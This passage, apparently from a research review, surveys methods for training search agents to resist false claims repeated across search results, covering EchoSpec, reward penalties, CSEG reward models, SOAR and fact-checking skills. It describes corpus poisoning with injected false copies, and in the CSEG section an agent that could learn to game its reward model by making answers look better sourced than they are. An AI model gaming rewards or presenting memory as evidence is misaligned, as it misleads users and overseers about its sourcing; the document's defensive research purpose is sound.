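The three versions found the primary source 53% to 72% of the time when the search results held one copy of the false claim instead of eight. Once they found it, eight copies misled them about as often as one did. Yang and colleagues conclude that copies do most of their harm by filling the top search results, which leads agents to stop searching early. Copies of a true claim shortened the search just as much, so the agents seem to have stopped as soon as any passage gave an answer.

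The comparison is not controlled, because the questions on which an agent finds the source may be easier in other ways. Another of the paper's tests suggests that too little searching is only part of the problem. When the researchers forced Search-R1 to search at least three times, it found the primary source for 29.5% of all questions instead of 13.3%, but eight copies still overturned 55.5% of its correct answers, down from 69.1%. Some of the extra queries were about the false answer. In a similar case, where Search-R1 was not forced to search more, the copies credited a song to Tim Hanseroth instead of his bandmate Phil Hanseroth. Search-R1 then searched for "Tim Hanseroth", learned that he was a songwriter in that band, and gave his name.

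### Five ways to alter a corpus

To train agents to resolve conflicts between sources, Yang and colleagues altered the training corpus in five ways, each with a known right answer. The last column illustrates each alteration with an invented example about a bridge that is still standing, where the primary source is an inspection record.

| Alteration | What changes | Right answer | Did the bridge collapse? |
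|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Rewordings of the primary source join the corpus | Unchanged | More pages repeat the inspection record: "no" |
| Inject | Copies of a false claim join the corpus | Unchanged | Many posts report a collapse: "no" |
| Consistent | Copies of a true but unsupported claim join the corpus | Unchanged | Many posts say the bridge is fine: "no" |
| Rewrite | The primary source now gives a different answer | The new answer | The record now reports a collapse: "yes" |
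| Delete | The primary source disappears | Abstain | No record remains: "undecided" |

The true and false copies are identical except for the answer, so an agent can't learn to recognise falsehoods by their style or number. For the deletions, the researchers repeatedly queried the search engine and hid passages that gave the answer, until none of the results contained it.

The "rewrite" version teaches the agent to report whatever the primary source says, even if this contradicts the agent's memory. That is right when the source is honest and up to date, but it would be dangerous when the source has a reason to lie, such as a government denying a death in its own prison.

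### The two training stages

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does now and then, and untrained models seldom searched past the copies. The first stage therefore gives the model examples to imitate. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, attempted the training questions with a temporary note that named the articles leading to the answer. The researchers kept an attempt only if it met three conditions:

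- It found the primary source and answered correctly, or abstained after at least three searches when the source was gone.
- It searched for an article named in the note only after that title had appeared in the question or in an earlier result.
- It never mentioned the note.

They then removed the note and trained the smaller model on the remaining 3,582 attempts. The model could learn from these, for example, to look up Flannery, find Hearst's name and then search for Hearst.

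The second stage is reinforcement learning with a more detailed reward. In each round, the model makes six attempts at a question with the original corpus and six with an altered one. It scores as follows:

- 1 for a correct answer after retrieving the primary source, or for abstaining when the source is gone
- 0.25 for a correct answer without retrieving the primary source
- 0 for abstaining when the corpus contains the answer
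- −λ (minus lambda) for anything else, where λ is a penalty that the designers choose

The model also earns a bonus for retrieving the primary source and the articles that lead to it, whether it then answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains. The bonus therefore encourages searching without encouraging guessing.

### When answering beats abstaining

The penalty λ determines how sure an agent should be before it answers, just as the penalty of 3 set a threshold of 75% in the proposed test for occurrence questions. If the agent has retrieved the primary source and its answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better when

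*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ = 1, the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, so the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If λ = 4, the threshold is 80%. If λ = 0, as in the Search-R1 reward, the threshold is zero, so the agent should guess however unsure it is. Yang and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in training, which gives a threshold of only about 9%. Without the primary source, the reward for a right answer falls from 1 to 0.25, which raises the threshold to about 29%.

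This derivation assumes that the corpus contains the answer. If the agent thinks the source is missing with probability *q*, abstaining has an expected reward of *q*, and answering is better only when *p* exceeds (λ + *q*) / (1 + λ). With λ = 1 and *q* = 0.2, the threshold is 60% instead of 50%. An agent that finds only anonymous posts about a collapse should therefore require more confidence than it would if the corpus were certain to contain the answer, because "undecided" may well be correct.

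GRPO, the usual training algorithm, can cancel the effect of λ when it compares attempts at the same question. It subtracts their average score from each score, then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two of six attempts abstain and score 0, and the other four are wrong and score −λ. The average is −2λ/3, so the abstentions are 2λ/3 above it and the wrong answers λ/3 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.47λ, so dividing by it cancels λ. The abstentions end up with a score of about 1.41 and the wrong answers with about −0.71, whether λ is 0.1 or 4.

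The cancellation happens only when no attempt at a question succeeds, which is common on hard questions. With λ = 0.1, a wrong answer should be only slightly worse than an abstention, but the division makes the difference as large as it would be under a heavy penalty. Yang and colleagues' model soon abstained on 61% to 79% of questions it could have answered. They fixed this by subtracting the average without dividing.

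The reported penalties range from 0 to 0.2. In a version without the first training stage, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 0.2 raised abstention on deleted sources from 31% to 45% and lowered accuracy on the unaltered corpus from 24.7% to 20.9%. A penalty of 4 might not work here, because the agent is right only about a quarter of the time and could learn to abstain on nearly everything.

### What EchoSpec achieved

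All the systems in the next table use 7-billion-parameter models. The first column of figures again covers only questions that a system had answered correctly on the unaltered corpus, and the other columns cover all questions. Yang and colleagues use "reach" to mean finding the primary source for both sets of questions, so they report two reach figures for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, 20.1% and 7.1%.

| System | Correct answers overturned by eight copies | Found the primary source despite eight copies | Correct despite eight copies | Abstained when the source was gone |
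|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Search-R1 | 69.1% | 13.3% | 6.8% | 0.2% |
| Penalty for wrong answers, no examples | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| EchoSpec, examples only | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
| EchoSpec, both stages | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| TrustRAG filter, no search training | 22.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 48.0% |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 12.8% | 29.4% | 19.0% | 36.5% |

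EchoSpec halved the share of answers that the copies overturned and more than tripled the share of questions for which the agent found the primary source. It worked about as well on two other small models and with two search engines not used in training. EchoSpec must also have made the agent less willing to believe unsupported claims, because better searching can't explain the whole improvement. When forced to search three times, Search-R1 found the source slightly more often than the agent trained with EchoSpec, yet the copies overturned nearly twice as many of its correct answers.

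TrustRAG, which groups similar passages and discards those it suspects were planted, resisted eight copies of a false passage better than EchoSpec did. But it was much worse against one copy (35.4% overturned, compared with 14.3%), presumably because a single false passage has no near-duplicates to be grouped with. The two work well together because TrustRAG removes copies and EchoSpec keeps searching for the source they displaced.

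Even EchoSpec answered only 16.7% of questions correctly when the corpus contained eight copies, compared with 27.3% on the unaltered corpus. It also depended on familiar wording. The copies overturned 19.0% of its correct answers when they came from the same model as the training copies, and 38.8% when they came from a different model.

The agent's abstentions are only weak evidence that a source is missing. It abstained on 37.6% of questions when the source had been deleted and on 27.8% when it was available, a likelihood ratio of about 1.35. Without the penalty, the agent guessed more often when the source was deleted (abstaining on 20.6% of questions), but the copies overturned no more answers than before.

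The method also requires training questions with a known primary source, which a breaking story may not have. Yang and colleagues leave live web search, manipulated rankings and compromised sources to future work. Their models are all small by current standards. Larger models may still need this kind of training, since GPT-5.4 also stopped too soon when the DRNoise test added one false document.

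### Why reinforcement learning needs something to build on

The first training stage accounts for much of EchoSpec's success. With similar rewards but no examples, the copies overturned 69.4% of correct answers. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained on its own examples instead of the larger model's, the copies overturned 51.5%.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, which studies how reinforcement learning changes the balance between a strong prior and new evidence. Their models were tiny and played text puzzles instead of searching the web, but this let the researchers calculate the right choice at every step.

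In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times in five. In 5% of games the lock has changed, so the key never works and only a hammer does. The odds that the lock has changed start at 1 to 19, and each failed attempt with the key multiplies them by 5, because the key always fails on a changed lock and fails 20% of the time on an unchanged one. The probability that the lock has changed therefore rises to 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On the last move, the hammer is the better choice if that probability is above about 44%.

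The models were first trained on nine million games in which a player chose the hammer exactly as often as these probabilities suggested. They copied its choices closely, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed those figures to 10% and 77%, making the models more decisive in both directions, although most of the rewards they received came from using the key.

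That worked only when the switch to the hammer appeared often enough in the early games. When it appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions made after two failures, the models did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. They kept earning rewards with the key and used the hammer even less than before.

Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem, so a group of attempts teaches the switch only if at least one of them makes it and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether a run would learn the switch by estimating, before training, how many groups would contain such a success. One run in ten learned it when the estimate was about 10 groups, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that had previously been too rare. The threshold of 35 applies to this puzzle and training method, so a search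 agent would need its own estimate.

If the same principle holds for search agents, rewarding an agent for overruling eight copies of the same report achieves little unless the agent already does this sometimes. This may also apply to surprising news. An agent that always dismisses reports that a president has been captured never earns the reward for accepting a true one, and training it on hoaxes would strengthen the habit. Its designers could add examples of surprising events that did happen and show how an agent confirmed them.

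Reinforcement learning also made how often the puzzle models chose each option a worse guide to the probabilities. If the lock has a 57% chance of having changed, a model that picks the hammer 77% of the time is choosing well, but 77% is a poor estimate of that chance. Similarly, how often a trained agent answers "yes" over repeated attempts may not match the chance that the event happened.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

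EchoSpec rewards an agent for retrieving a source but doesn't check whether the written answer uses it properly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* describes a reward for the writing that comes from a reward model, a model trained to score answers. The model applies the six-step CSEG scheme to grade how an answer uses its sources.

Ordinary answers are poor training material for such a model because few reach the later steps. In one set, 2,636 examples tested whether the answer cited anything, but only 72 tested whether it attributed a conflict to the right sources. The researchers therefore built 4,607 cases in the same way as their benchmark but from different questions, then split them into 17,477 examples, one per step. With equal amounts of data, models trained on constructed cases were 12.6 to 20.2 percentage points more accurate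 than models trained on ordinary answers.

The training again had two stages. The small model first imitated explanations and verdicts from Qwen3-32B, using only those with correct verdicts, and then practised with a reward for correct verdicts. This raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the CSEG benchmark from 38.3% to 83.9%. Imitation alone reached 54.7% and practice alone 73.5%. The best model without this training, GLM-5.3-Flash, was 2.8 points more accurate, but it is 80 times larger and wrote over six times as much text per verdict. Model size and output length matter here because training an agent takes hundreds of thousands of verdicts.

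The researchers then used the small reward model to train Qwen3-8B. They fixed the retrieved pages for each question, so the agent could only write the answer. The reward increased linearly from 0 for a score of 1 to 1 for a score of 7, and did not depend on whether the answer was true. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not used in this training, graded the agent's answers to 512 questions before and after training. The mean score rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

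The distribution of scores shows what the agent learned. The table gives the share of answers reaching each step that failed there, calculated from the published counts.

| Step | Failed before training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | 36% | 4% |
| 2. Several sources | 13% | 1% |
| 3. Independence | 43% | 35% |
| 4. Noticing conflict | 39% | 35% |
| 5. Attributing a conflict, or stating agreement accurately | 54% | 60% |

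The agent learned to cite several pages but became only slightly better at telling copies from independent sources or noticing contradictions. The comparison is rough because more answers reached the later steps after training, and some of these may have been harder. But the number of answers that cited several pages with a single origin rose from 123 to 172. Many of these answers might have cited nothing before training.

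An agent trained on this reward could therefore learn to make its answers look better sourced than they are. When all its pages share one origin, the agent can score above 3 only if the reward model mistakes copies for independent sources, and training would then favour whatever phrasing causes that mistake. The paper proposes checking for this by counting answers that score higher than any honest answer based on the same pages could, but it does not report the count. Including correctness in the reward would help. Letting the agent search again would also help, because it could then look for a second source instead of presenting copies of the first as independent.

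### Separating memory from retrieved pages

An agent can also present something it remembers as if it had found it by searching. In *SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), each time the agent writes a query, the system retrieves passages and separately prompts the model for what it remembers, without showing it the earlier reasoning. The system then displays both, labelled by origin. The agent must declare which one it relied on, and part of the reward is for giving an answer that matches that source.

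Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the agents' reasoning was based on the information they had. In a 3-billion-parameter model, 4.05% of the reasoning was not, compared with 16.08% for Search-R1. Average accuracy across seven sets of questions was 41.4%, compared with 37.2% for Search-R1.

This could help with recent events. If an agent had to label "Maduro remains president" as a memory, the agent or its user could more easily notice that the memory predated the raid. But the label doesn't show how old a memory is, and the default reward only checks whether the declared source contains the answer's exact text. Questions about whether an event happened would need a better check, because a page can establish that a minister resigned without containing the word "yes". SOAR also treats all retrieved pages as one source and leaves conflicts among web pages to future work.

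### Methods without retraining

Retraining requires access to a model's parameters, which users of commercial models don't have. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) instead gave agents written instructions based on the public guidelines of fact-checkers at the news agency Agence France-Presse. A language model turned the guidelines into a "skill" with a main file and ten reference files. These explain how to write queries, check whether sources are independent, treat denials and missing evidence, and decide when to stop. At each step, the agent opens only the files it needs.

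The test used 491 claims that fact-checkers had examined, each with four possible verdicts. The agents searched a prepared collection of pages, many of them irrelevant.

| Model | Accuracy without the skill | Accuracy with the skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% |

The last gain could be due to chance. Three models also improved by 5.6 to 7 points on a smaller set of claims, using live web search limited to pages that predated each claim. How the instructions were written mattered, since the original guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of the benefit came from using the skill during the search. This fits EchoSpec's finding that an agent must look for the right page before weighing it.

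One claim was that Amy Coney Barrett said at her US Supreme Court confirmation hearing that she used no notes because she had seven children and was used to stupid questions. Without the skill, the agent accepted the whole claim after finding that she had held up a blank notepad. With the skill, it treated the remark as a separate event, looked for a transcript or video, found no source for the words and rejected the claim. This reasoning is sound if the search would have found a remark made at such a widely watched hearing.

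The same strictness made the agent misjudge a claim that 52% of Nigerians lived in urban areas. It had estimates of about 53%, but called the evidence insufficient because it had no official figure for the exact year. An agent could similarly refuse to confirm a resignation because it hadn't found a resignation letter, even though it had found the successor's appointment.

The skill also makes each check more expensive, because the agent reads more. With GPT-4o, the cost per claim rose from 1.1 to 7.0 US cents. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4o mini with the skill was both cheaper and more accurate than GPT-4o without it.

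MADAM-RAG, a 2025 system, has agents debate the answer to a question. Each agent reads one retrieved document and answers from it alone. Another model compares the answers, and the agents can revise theirs in later rounds. This prevents one long or forceful page from dominating the others and lets the agent that read a dissenting page defend it.

In Yang and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a single false copy overturned 7.4% of MADAM-RAG's correct answers, and eight copies overturned 48.4%. If copies fill the search results, most of the debating agents will argue for the same false claim, and none will have read the primary source. The system also abstained on 76% of questions even with the unaltered corpus. A stronger model might debate better, but it still couldn't use a page that the search had missed.

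### Matching the method to the fault

| Fault in the agent | Method that reduced it | What the method can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| It stops at the first answer | EchoSpec or fact-checkers' guidelines | A primary source that is dishonest or offline |
| It guesses when evidence is missing | A penalty for wrong answers | Poor judgement of whether evidence is missing |
| It cites too little | CSEG reward | A false answer with good citations |
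| It passes off memory as evidence | SOAR | Conflicts among the retrieved pages |
| One false page sways it | Debate | Search results full of copies |

These methods act at different points, so a developer could combine several. Yang and colleagues did this by removing passages with similar meanings before their trained agent saw the results. This freed space in the results, and the agent found the primary source for 36.2% of questions instead of 25.8%. However, the copies that remained still overturned 28.7% of its correct answers.

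A user of a commercial agent can change only its instructions and perhaps filter its search results. The fact-checkers' guidelines are the best-tested option for such a user. They also apply more directly than the other methods to questions about whether an event happened, because fact-checkers often have to establish whether somebody said or did something. A developer who can retrain the model has more options, but would first need training questions about whether events happened, with "yes", "no" and "undecided" each sometimes the right answer. EchoSpec's questions ask for names and dates, so an agent trained on them never learns to answer "no" when a search that should have found reports of an event finds none.
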